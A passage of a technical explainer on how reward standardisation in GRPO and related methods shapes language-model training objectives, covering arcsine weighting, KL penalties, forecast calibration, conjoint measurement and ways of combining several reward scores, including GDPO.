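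Davis and Recht point out that the choice of curve doesn't always matter. With a single question, every increasing curve ranks policies the same way. With many questions, a model flexible enough to answer all of them correctly every time maximises all of these curves. They compare choosing a curve to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, and they see no reason to prefer any curve to p itself. The curve matters when questions compete for a model's capacity or when training stops early, and at least one of these is usually true for large language models.

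### Small groups weaken the effect

The arcsine curve describes very large groups, but common group sizes are 8 and 16. At a success rate of 1%, most groups of eight contain no right answer and add nothing to the update, which lowers the average weight. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that with G answers per group the weight always lies between 2(G − 1)/G and √(G − 1), which is between 1.75 and 2.65 for groups of eight. Averaging over every possible group gives the exact figures for the example.

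| Group size | Weight at 50% | Weight at 1% | Gain from 50% to 55% | Gain from 1% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 1.86 | 2.61 | 0.093 | 0.051 |
| 32 | 1.97 | 5.13 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 10.05 | 0.100 | 0.148 |

With groups of two, GRPO maximises the plain success rate. With groups of eight, the rise from 50% to 55% still counts for more, and this reverses only when groups are larger than 32. GRPO maximises an arcsine only in the limit of large groups, so describing it that way exaggerates how much a typical run favours rare successes. Rejection sampling also favours rare successes less when it draws fewer answers. If it draws eight answers per question and skips questions with no right ones, its weight at a 1% success rate is about 7.7 instead of 100.

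For a single group, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives an exact formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(G − k))/G when k of the G answers are right. GRPO's update is

σ × (average direction of the right answers − average direction of the wrong ones),

where an answer's direction is the parameter change that makes it more likely. *Dr. GRPO*, a variant that leaves out the division, has σ² in place of σ. DAPO keeps σ but discards the groups where it is zero. A group of eight has σ = 0.33 with one right answer and σ = 0.5 with four. If the directions are equally far apart, the lopsided group's update is 66% as long as the even group's under GRPO and 44% as long under Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the lead of evenly split groups without removing it.

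The size of this effect depends on the mix of problems. "Three Operations on One Number" applies the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. In very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

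That simulation trained on 6,000 artificial questions for 150 steps. The quarter that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. This is weaker evidence for the division than it looks, because each question had its own parameter, so questions could not compete, and both methods had the same optimum. Dividing by the standard deviation, which never exceeds 0.5 here, also at least doubles every update, so some of GRPO's lead may come from larger steps.

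### With a KL penalty, the optimum moves

Davis and Recht's limit no longer holds once training includes a KL penalty, because the best policy then doesn't answer everything correctly. How often it answers correctly depends on the slope of the curve, even for one question. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO converges to a different policy from the optimal one under RLHF's objective. With the usual KL penalty and very large groups, GRPO multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/(βσ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward once training converges. RLHF multiplies them by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the final success rates are as follows.

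| Starting success rate | Raw rewards | Standardised, groups of eight | Standardised, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 9.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 23% | 42% | 45% |
| 50% | 73% | 91% | 100% |

In the bottom right corner, the penalty no longer restrains the model at all. As the model approaches certainty, σ shrinks, and the push from the reward grows faster than the penalty does. Lowering β on raw rewards could not reproduce the last column, since each row would need a different β. Vojnovic and Yun add that GRPO's own penalty term is essentially equivalent to what they call the reverse KL divergence, and Zhang and Ba call the forward divergence, which averages over answers from the starting policy instead of the new one. This also changes the outcome, so a designer who wants the RLHF optimum has to replace that term as well as stop dividing by σ.

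When graded rewards are standardised within groups of two, only their order is kept. The higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, however far apart they are, so coding a judge's grades as 1, 2, 3 or as 1, 2, 10 makes no difference. Like other purely ordinal learners, the optimizer therefore gives too little weight to rare disasters.

### Forecasts that become too confident

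Even without any penalty, standardising can change the target for a single question when the reward depends on chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to report the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is a *proper scoring rule*, so reporting the true probability gives the highest expected reward.

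Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of a group's reports are 70% and the other half 90%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for reporting 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Standardised advantage of 70% | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Standardised advantage of 90% | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The honest report earns more on average, yet GRPO makes the overconfident 90% report more likely. All reports in the group are scored on the same outcome, so the standard deviation that GRPO divides by depends on whether the event happens. Under the raw rewards, the 90% report loses 4.4 times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss and the gain equal.

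Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with many possible outcomes. In large groups, each update pushes reports towards a distorted target in which the probability of an outcome is proportional to

(true probability of the outcome) / (standard deviation of the rewards if it occurs + δ).

In the example, the distorted target is about 91%. As reports rise towards it, the two standard deviations move further apart, which raises the target again. Bereket and Leskovec also describe this feedback loop. The distortion doesn't always produce overconfidence. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the standard deviations are 1, 2 and 2, the target becomes 67%, 20% and 13%. If they are 2, 1 and 1, it becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, so the second outcome has the highest target probability instead of the first. The target is correct only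 when all the standard deviations are equal.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With standardised rewards, the model learned to report 1% for every category whose true probability was below one half and 99% for every category whose true probability was above one half. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on data from real gene-editing experiments to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies.

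| Training method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

When the predictions were converted to yes or no, all the methods were about equally accurate, at 75% in the simulation and 67% or 68% on the gene experiments, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

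Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger model. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, and let it search an archive of news published before each forecast date. They tested it on 230 later events using the *Brier score*, the summed squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better. Before this training, the model scored 0.731.

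| Reward used in training | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training. The runs on the logarithmic score are the cleaner comparison, because in the other pair the standardised model gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, against 3 without the division. These unusable answers account for about half of the gap in that pair. Among usable forecasts, the differences in accuracy were again not statistically significant.

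### Where the KL penalty goes

A designer can subtract a KL penalty from the reward before GRPO standardises it, or add the penalty to the update afterwards. Without standardising, the two versions have the same optimum. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that standardising removes this equivalence. A penalty inside the reward changes the group's mean and standard deviation, and GRPO then divides the penalty by that standard deviation along with the rest of the reward. Its strength therefore varies between questions, whereas a penalty added afterwards has strength β on every question.

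Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, β is 0.001, and the logarithm of the ratio between the current and starting probabilities is 1 for four of the answers and 3 for the other four. If the penalty is subtracted from the reward before standardising, the rewards are 0.999 and 0.997. Their standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if four answers had been wrong. If the penalty is applied after standardising, the advantages from the reward are zero and the penalties are only 0.001 and 0.003.

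Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Training collapsed at all three sizes when the penalty was inside the reward, but at none when it was outside. They also propose counting the penalties on all later tokens against each token, since each token affects those that follow. With the largest model, this method scored higher than the usual penalty on all six mathematics tests, but results with the smaller models were mixed.

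Moving the penalty outside the reward still leaves the goal changed, because GRPO divides the reward, but not the penalty, by σ. The reward for a right answer can therefore offset the penalty for five times as much movement from the starting policy on a question where σ is 0.1 as on one where it is 0.5.

### Equal noise is not equal importance

There is a statistical case for dividing. When a success rate p is estimated from 100 answers, the typical error is 5 percentage points if p is 50% but only 1 point if p is 1%. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompts Live on an Arc* that on the scale arcsin √p, the variance of the error from n answers is about 1/(4n) at almost every success rate. A rise from 1% to 3% therefore stands out from the noise more clearly than a rise from 50% to 55%, and it also increases the arcsine objective more. But an easily detected improvement may not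 matter much, as with the corrected spelling mistake that nearly everyone prefers.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a choice of step size. When a model almost always passes or almost always fails a question, its success rate changes almost linearly with the parameters, so training can safely take longer steps. They prove a better guarantee on learning speed for GRPO than for REINFORCE when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. On school and competition mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with the division than without it, mostly in the middle of training, when the standard deviations differed most between questions. With 7 billion parameters, the difference was not statistically significant. The proof assumes that learning one question never interferes with learning another. This removes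 the competition between questions that makes the choice of curve matter, so the result supports longer steps but does not show that the arcsine is a good goal.

Dividing by the standard deviation need not change the goal if question sampling compensates for it. Ge and colleagues also tested a version that samples questions in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides by it as usual. A question with σ = 0.1 gets five times the multiplier of one with σ = 0.5 but is sampled a fifth as often, so on average training still follows the gradient of the plain success rate. This version kept a small lead at 7 billion parameters. For forecasts, where the division distorts the target itself, the evidence favours dropping the division.

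A team that wants to favour hard questions can choose a curve deliberately. Davis and Recht show how to turn almost any smooth curve into weights for right and wrong answers. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows how to translate in both directions between adjusted advantages and the objective they imply. For example, if users will draw eight answers and need only one to be right, the natural objective is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. Its weight is 7.5 at a success rate of 1%, 0.06 at 50% and almost nothing at 99%, where the arcsine's weight rises back to 10.

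## When can several scores be added at all?

A judge may give an answer one score for helpfulness and another for safety, but an optimizer needs a single reward. Designers usually multiply each score by a weight and add the results. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as by far the most popular way to combine several objectives in Markov decision processes. Before choosing weights, a designer needs to know whether any weighted sum can rank the answers as intended.

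### Conditions for a sum

Suppose a designer wants good style to improve the ranking of a correct answer but make no difference to a wrong one. A weighted sum can't produce this ranking, whatever the weights, because good style adds the same amount to every answer. Transforming each score separately before adding them doesn't help either.

The theory of when scores can be added is called *additive conjoint measurement*. The economist Gérard Debreu published one version in 1960, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a more general one in 1964. The theory starts from a ranking of whole options, such as answers with different combinations of correctness and style. The aim is to give each level of each attribute a value so that ranking the options by their total values reproduces the original ranking.

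The main condition is *independence*. If two options are the same on some attributes, those shared values must not affect which option is better. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, stress that this condition is almost universally accepted but easily fails. Diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish violate it. So does someone who prefers steak tomorrow if they eat pizza today, but pizza tomorrow if they eat steak today. Many analysts reply that such failures come from a poor choice of attributes, and that variety should be a separate attribute. The designer who cares about style only in correct answers can do something similar by setting the style score of every wrong answer to zero before adding.

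Independence alone does not guarantee that a sum exists. Suppose answers get a grade of A, B or C for correctness and 1, 2 or 3 for style, with A and 1 the best. Relabelled in this way, one of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples is the ranking

A1 > B1 > A2 > A3 > B2 > C1 > C2 > B3 > C3.

In this ranking, a better grade always helps, whatever the other grade is, but no values for the individual grades can be added to reproduce the ranking. It places C2 above B3 and B1 above A2. If values could be added, we could combine these two comparisons and cancel the B and the 2 from both sides, which would put C1 above A3. But the ranking has A3 above C1. A designer can check for such contradictions with linear programming, because each comparison is an inequality between sums of unknown values, and linear programming tests whether any values satisfy all the inequalities.

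If the attributes vary finely enough, trade-offs also show how large the gaps between levels are. In another of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, a consultant is choosing an office. Raising the share of clients who live nearby from 70% to 78% would just make up for five extra minutes of commuting, and raising it from 78% to 88% would just make up for the same five extra minutes. The two increases are therefore worth the same. Repeating the comparison gives a series of equally valued steps, much as laying copies of a rod end to end measures a length. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed gambles to give the gaps a meaning, but here choices between options with certain outcomes are enough.

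With only two attributes, the steps must also satisfy the *Thomsen condition*. Write (1, 0) for one step on the first attribute and none on the second. If (1, 0) is as good as (0, 1), and (2, 0) is as good as (0, 2), then (2, 1) must be as good as (1, 2). With three or more attributes that matter, the other conditions already ensure this, including the technical condition that no level is infinitely better than another.

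When all the conditions hold, the values are almost unique. Any other set of values that reproduces the ranking has the form

new value = a × old value + b,

where b can differ between attributes but a must be the same positive number for all of them. Bouyssou and Pirlot call the results "interval scales with a common unit". A designer may shift each score freely, but must multiply all of them by the same number.

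With only a few grades, the ranking determines less. Suppose correctness has three grades (A, B and C), style has two (1 and 2), and the ranking is A1 > B1 > A2 > C1 > B2 > C2. If A is worth 3, C is worth 0, and the style grades are worth 3 and 0.5, then B can be worth 1 or 2, a third or two-thirds of the way from C to A, without changing the ranking. So a rubric with three grades can leave much of the spacing between them undetermined even when the judge has ranked every combination.

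### Exchange rates

Two answers show why the shared multiplier matters.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum with helpfulness × 10 | Sum with 5 added to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| Answer Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

Adding 5 to either score raises the sums for X and Y equally, so Y stays ahead. Multiplying helpfulness by 10 puts X ahead because it changes the *exchange rate*, which is how much of one score the optimizer will give up for one unit of another. The optimizer will give up at most one unit of safety for a unit of helpfulness with the plain sum, and at most ten after the multiplication. X has 0.3 more helpfulness than Y and 0.4 less safety, so X wins whenever a unit of helpfulness is worth more than 4/3 units of safety.

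Helpfulness may count ten times as much in the sum because someone decided it should, or only because its judge marks out of 10 and the other judge marks out of 1. The second case is a *spurious trade-off*, an exchange rate that comes from the units or spread of the scores rather than from anyone's judgement.

Measuring everything in the same unit doesn't solve the problem. Roberts and colleagues describe early attempts to measure air pollution by adding up the mass of each pollutant. By that measure, carbon monoxide made up more than half of all air pollution. But a gram of carbon monoxide does far less harm than a gram of nitrogen dioxide, and US standards at the time allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide but only 330 of nitrogen dioxide. When analysts divided each pollutant's mass by its permitted level before adding, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2%, and stationary sources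 such as power plants fell from the second-largest source of pollution to the fourth. Both sets of conclusions are meaningful in the technical sense, since they hold whether one weighs the pollutants in grams or pounds, but the first set depends on the assumption that a gram of any pollutant is equally harmful.

The second index treats five pollutants at 20% of their limits as no better than one at 100%, which is doubtful if low levels do no harm. Sulphur dioxide does more harm when there are particles in the air, so the amount of ozone that is as bad as a gram of sulphur dioxide depends on the level of particles. This violates independence, and no fixed weights can represent it.

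Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a "common but critical mistake" to set weights by asking whether one attribute is more important than another. A weight applies to one unit of a score, so it has to change whenever the unit does. It makes more sense to ask how much safety a designer would give up to raise helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.9.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave another argument for adding, based on gambles. His *aggregation theorem* is about combining what is good for different people into what is good overall. It assumes that each person's good and the overall good meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It also assumes the *ex ante Pareto* principle: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the overall good is a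 weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) derive this in a few steps in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The same steps work if helpfulness and safety take the place of two people. Let h and s be utilities between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and safety.

1. Set the overall worth of (0, 0) to 0 and that of (1, 1) to 1. Call the worth of (1, 0) w and the worth of (0, 1) v.
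2. For helpfulness, a certain h is as good as a chance h of 1 and otherwise 0. If safety is 0 throughout, the principle makes the two equally good overall, so (h, 0) is worth h × w. Likewise, (0, s) is worth s × v.
3. Compare a coin flip between (h, s) and (0, 0) with a coin flip between (h, 0) and (0, s). Helpfulness has an even chance of being h or 0 in both flips, and safety has an even chance of being s or 0. The flips are therefore equally good overall, which means that half the worth of (h, s) equals half of hw + sv.

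The worth of (h, s) is therefore w × h + v × s.

The argument doesn't determine w and v. The designer has to judge how good a perfectly helpful but completely unsafe answer is compared with a perfectly safe but completely unhelpful one. An unweighted sum requires the same judgement, because each utility has an arbitrary unit and one can always choose units that make both weights 1. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts the objection that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach an unweighted sum for people by adding a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. There is no comparable reason to think that swapping an answer's helpfulness and safety scores leaves it equally good.

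The third step fails for the designer who values style only in correct answers. Suppose one coin flip chooses between a correct, stylish answer and a wrong, clumsy one, and another chooses between a correct, clumsy answer and a wrong, stylish one. The chances of correctness and of style are the same in both flips, but the designer prefers the first because only it can produce an answer that is both correct and stylish.

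*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out two further limits. The conditions rule out any good that is infinitely more valuable than another, so they exclude the view that no amount of helpfulness makes up for a dangerous answer. The theorem also applies only when the probabilities are objective or everyone agrees on them.

The best-known objection, from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities that may not be proportional to well-being. Harsanyi wanted to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, but his utilities come from preferences among gambles. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, the sum is about 3.2. The equal outcome then has the higher total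 utility, although total well-being is the same in both. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) puts the objection in terms of scale types. It rests on the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal, whereas Harsanyi's conclusion needs utilities whose differences have a meaning.

Harsanyi dismissed Sen's distinction as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends him by arguing that "well-being" did not refer to a precise quantity before decision theory provided one, and that Harsanyi chose a reasonable way to make a vague word exact. Similarly, saying that one box is twice the size of another could mean twice the side length or twice the volume, and there may be no fact about which is the real size.

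The distinction matters for rewards whoever is right about ethics. A judge's safety marks usually come from a rubric rather than from choices between gambles, so they may not reflect the designer's attitude to risk. If the designer prefers a certain 5 to a coin flip between 0 and 10, they need to apply a concave function to the marks before adding them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the same function determines attitudes to both risk and inequality. If the designer adds the square roots of the helpfulness and safety marks with equal weights, the sum also ranks an answer with marks of 5 and 5 above one with 10 and 0.

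### Options that no weights select

Suppose an assistant can give three answers, with helpfulness and safety scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). Each is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other answer is at least as good on both scores and better on one. If we add the two scores with weights w and 1 − w, the first two answers total w and 1 − w, and the larger of these is always at least 0.5. The third answer always totals 0.45, so no choice of weights makes it the highest-scoring answer.

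*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) calls this a fundamental disadvantage of weighted sums. On a graph of the Pareto-optimal options, a weighted sum can't find any that lie in a dent in the frontier, such as the balanced answer.

A policy that gives the two extreme answers equally often averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced answer on both scores. So if only averages matter, we lose nothing by using weighted sums. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some choice of weights when policies can be random, though this can fail when they must be deterministic. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains why no policy can beat a mixture of the two extremes on both averages. With equal weights, the extremes and all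 their mixtures have the same weighted sum, which is higher than that of any other available policy. A policy with higher averages on both scores would have a higher sum, so no such policy exists.

However, an option can be best for some weights and still not be selected. With equal weights, an even mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores the same as always giving either one, so nothing makes the optimizer choose the mixture. With any other weights, it gives only one of the two extreme answers. Adjusting the weights can therefore switch the optimizer from one extreme to the other, but can't make it choose a mixture.

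The even mixture also gives every user either a helpful, unsafe answer or a safe, useless one, never a balanced one. To prevent this, the designer has to apply a nonlinear function to each answer's scores before averaging. *gTLO* (2022) distinguishes the *scalarised expected return*, which averages the scores and then combines them, from the *expected scalarised return*, which combines the scores for each outcome and then averages the results. The two agree for weighted sums but generally not for nonlinear functions.

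| How the designer combines the scores | Always (0.45, 0.45) | Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Average each score, take square roots, add | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| Take square roots for each answer, add, average | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Average each score, multiply | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Multiply for each answer, average | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Applying the curve after averaging each score still favours the mixture, while applying it to each answer's scores before averaging favours the balanced answer. Which order to use depends on whether good results can make up for bad ones. A delivery robot that alternates between a fast, noisy route and a slow, quiet one might suit residents who live with it all month, but a patient who receives one piece of medical advice is no safer because someone else received safe advice.

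Adding the square roots of an answer's scores is still addition, so the problem was with adding the raw scores. Conjoint measurement is a way to find curves that transform the scores so that their sum represents the intended order.

"An Empirical Investigation" describes another option, which is to set minimum levels for some scores and then maximise another. If safety must be at least 0.4, this rule excludes (1, 0) and picks the balanced answer, which is the more helpful of the remaining two.

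### Multiplying instead

Multiplying scores removes the need for a shared unit. If answer X scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and answer Y scores 0.6 for both, their products are 0.18 and 0.36. Multiplying helpfulness by 10 makes the products 1.8 and 3.6, so Y stays ahead. But with the original scores, adding 5 to safety makes the products 4.68 and 3.36, which puts X ahead. Products therefore suit ratio scales, which have a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit.

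| Way of combining positive scores | Free to differ between scores | Must be the same for all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Added constant | Multiplier |
| Product | Multiplier | Power |

The two rows are versions of the same result, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Luce and Narens (1983) note that the laws of classical physics conventionally use products, but that taking logarithms gives an equally satisfactory sum. Wang and colleagues interpret their sum of log-sigmoid rewards as a logical AND, and that sum is also the logarithm of a product of probabilities.

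Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that the two forms are equivalent only if the total conveys nothing but an order. The product and the sum of logarithms can lead to different choices when an optimizer averages them. Compare an answer that always scores (0.5, 0.5) with a coin flip between (1, 1) and (0.1, 0.1). The average product is 0.25 for the certain answer and about 0.5 for the flip. The average sum of logarithms is −1.39 for the certain answer and −2.30 for the flip, so the preference reverses.

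The *geometric mean* of n scores is the nth root of their product. Fleming and Wallace made the classic case for it in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), a paper on tests of computer speed. Engineers often divide each running time by that of a reference machine and then average the ratios. The textbook section *Choosing the Right Mean* shows how averaging the ratios can go wrong with two machines.

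| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Second program | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Ordinary mean of times relative to A | 1 | 5.05 |
| Ordinary mean of times relative to B | 5.05 | 1 |
| Geometric mean, relative to either | 1 | 1 |

Whichever machine, A or B, is used as the reference looks about five times as fast as the other. The geometric mean gives the same comparison with either reference, because the reference times cancel.

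Adding scores is correct when they are all in seconds and the total time is what matters. Running each program once takes 1,001 seconds on A and 110 on B, so B is about nine times as fast for someone who needs both results. The geometric mean gives consistent comparisons, but it wrongly rates A and B as equal here, because halving the time of the one-second program improves it as much as halving that of the thousand-second program.

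A product of rewards also has an exchange rate, but it changes from answer to answer. If one score falls by a small percentage, the other has to rise by about the same percentage to keep the product the same. When helpfulness and safety are both 0.6, a small loss of helpfulness needs an equal gain in safety, but when helpfulness is 0.9 and safety is 0.2, the gain needed is only about a fifth as large as the loss. The units of the scores no longer matter, but an exchange rate in percentages may be just as far from what the designer wants.

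When scores are multiplied, a single zero makes the product zero. Answers with helpfulness and safety scores of (1, 0) and (0.1, 0) then receive the same reward, so training doesn't favor a helpful unsafe answer over a useless unsafe one. The designer may want this. If correctness is 0 or 1, the reward correctness × (1 + style) makes style count only in correct answers, which no sum of separate correctness and style values can do. The 1 is needed because without it, a correct answer with a style score of 0 would earn no more than a wrong one.

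Designers who multiply scores sometimes replace zeros with a small positive number to keep a training signal, but that number can then decide which answer ranks higher. If 0.01 replaces the zero in (1, 0), the product is 0.01, which is higher than the 0.0025 of an answer scoring (0.05, 0.05). If 0.001 replaces it, the other answer ranks higher. Negative scores are worse, because −2 and −3 have the same product as 2 and 3.

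## What happens when language models are trained on a sum of unlike scores?

Developers often train a language model on several scores at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the required format and whether it is short enough. They usually add the scores and pass the sum to GRPO, which standardises it within each group of answers. Within a group, this preserves the relative weights of the scores because it shifts and scales the sum as a whole. In January 2026, a team at NVIDIA argued that this method discards useful information and that developers should standardise each score before adding them.

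### Two answers and two scores

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a minimal case. A model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns both points, the sums are 0 and 2. If the second earns only one point, the sums are 0 and 1. Standardising a group of two keeps only the order, so the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases. Training therefore reinforces the second answer equally strongly whether it earns one point or two.

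Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization or *GDPO*, changes the order of the steps.

1. For each score separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each standardised score by its weight and add the results.
3. Standardise these totals across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more scores does not make the updates larger.

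| Points earned by the two answers | GRPO on the sum | Sum minus its mean, no division | GDPO after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; one | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| None; both | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| One; both | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| Correctness only; format only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, so they report 0.71 and 1.41 where the table has 1 and 2. Not dividing by the standard deviation also gives the first two rows different advantages. Liu and colleagues object that, with more answers or more scores, this change produces only slightly more distinct advantages than GRPO does, while GDPO produces many more.

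### Tool calls and mathematics

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools. One score, from −3 to 3, measured how closely the model's calls matched the correct ones in tool names, parameter names and parameter values. The other score was 1 for a correctly formatted answer and 0 otherwise. Each run used 4,000 examples, four answers per question and 100 training steps. The results are averages over five runs.

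| Model | Training | Correct tool calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to unstable training, but the unequal ranges of the two scores may be a simpler explanation. If four answers are equally correct and only one has the right format, its advantage without GRPO's division is 0.75. If one answer has a correctness score of 3 and the other three have −3, its advantage is 4.5, six times as large. The division gives both of these answers an advantage of 1.73, so when only format varies, training reinforces it as strongly as it would correctness. The unequal ranges don't explain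 why the rate fell to zero instead of rising slowly, though a model optimized for correctness alone could easily lose the format by accident.

The second experiment gave mathematics answers one point for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Three models trained for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, generating 16 answers per problem. The results on the AIME competition were as follows.

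| Model | Accuracy: before, GRPO, GDPO | Over the length limit: before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

All three models were less accurate on AIME after training, but they lost less accuracy with GDPO than with GRPO. Across five test sets and three models, GDPO had the higher accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. Models trained with GDPO broke the length limit less often in all 15. After about 400 steps of GRPO, the smallest model's correctness began to fall and its longest answers began to get longer.

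### Some ties are intended

Liu and colleagues count distinct advantages, which assumes that every tie loses useful information. Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that if the other answers in a group stay fixed, an answer's advantage under GRPO depends only on the sum of its scores, whereas under GDPO it also depends on how the sum is divided among those scores. But a sum is meant to ignore that division. A designer who gives correctness and format equal weights has decided that a point of either is worth the same, so an answer with only the correctness point should tie with an answer that has only the format point.

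If the first of four answers earns only the correctness point, the second and third earn only the format point, and the fourth earns nothing, GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.58 each. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.73 and the two formatted ones 0.42 each, because correctness was rarer in this group. In a group with two correct answers and one formatted one, GDPO would give the formatted answer the larger advantage.

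GDPO doesn't break every tie of this kind. Suppose two of three answers earn only the first score and the third earns only the second. Under the formula Liu and colleagues give, each answer's two standardised scores cancel, so all three advantages are zero. They say, however, that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case.

How much a point for length counts relative to a point for correctness can also change a lot as the model learns. In a group of 16 with eight right answers and eight short ones, the two scores have the same standard deviation, so a right answer that is too long ties with a wrong one that is short. Now suppose that eight answers are still right but 15 are short, and the only long one is right. GDPO gives that answer −2.9 and gives a wrong, short answer −0.7, because a point for length now counts about twice as much as a point for correctness. The weights are the same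 in both groups, but long answers became rare as the model learned to be brief. That lowered the standard deviation of the length score, which increased the penalty for a long answer.

With pass/fail scores and very large groups, GDPO in effect maximises a sum of arcsine curves, one for each score, instead of a sum of success rates. Each curve steepens again as the success rate approaches 100%, which may be why GDPO's most consistent advantage in the mathematics experiment was eliminating the last few over-long answers.

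The raw sum isn't automatically better, because it can also set a spurious trade-off between the scores. In the tool-calling task, correctness spanned six points and format only one, a ratio that may come more from the scoring code than from a judgement about what matters. GDPO makes the trade-off depend on the scores' current spread instead of their ranges, and that can be spurious too. A designer who knows the intended trade-off can weight the raw scores to match it before adding them, and GRPO will apply it within every group.

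### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

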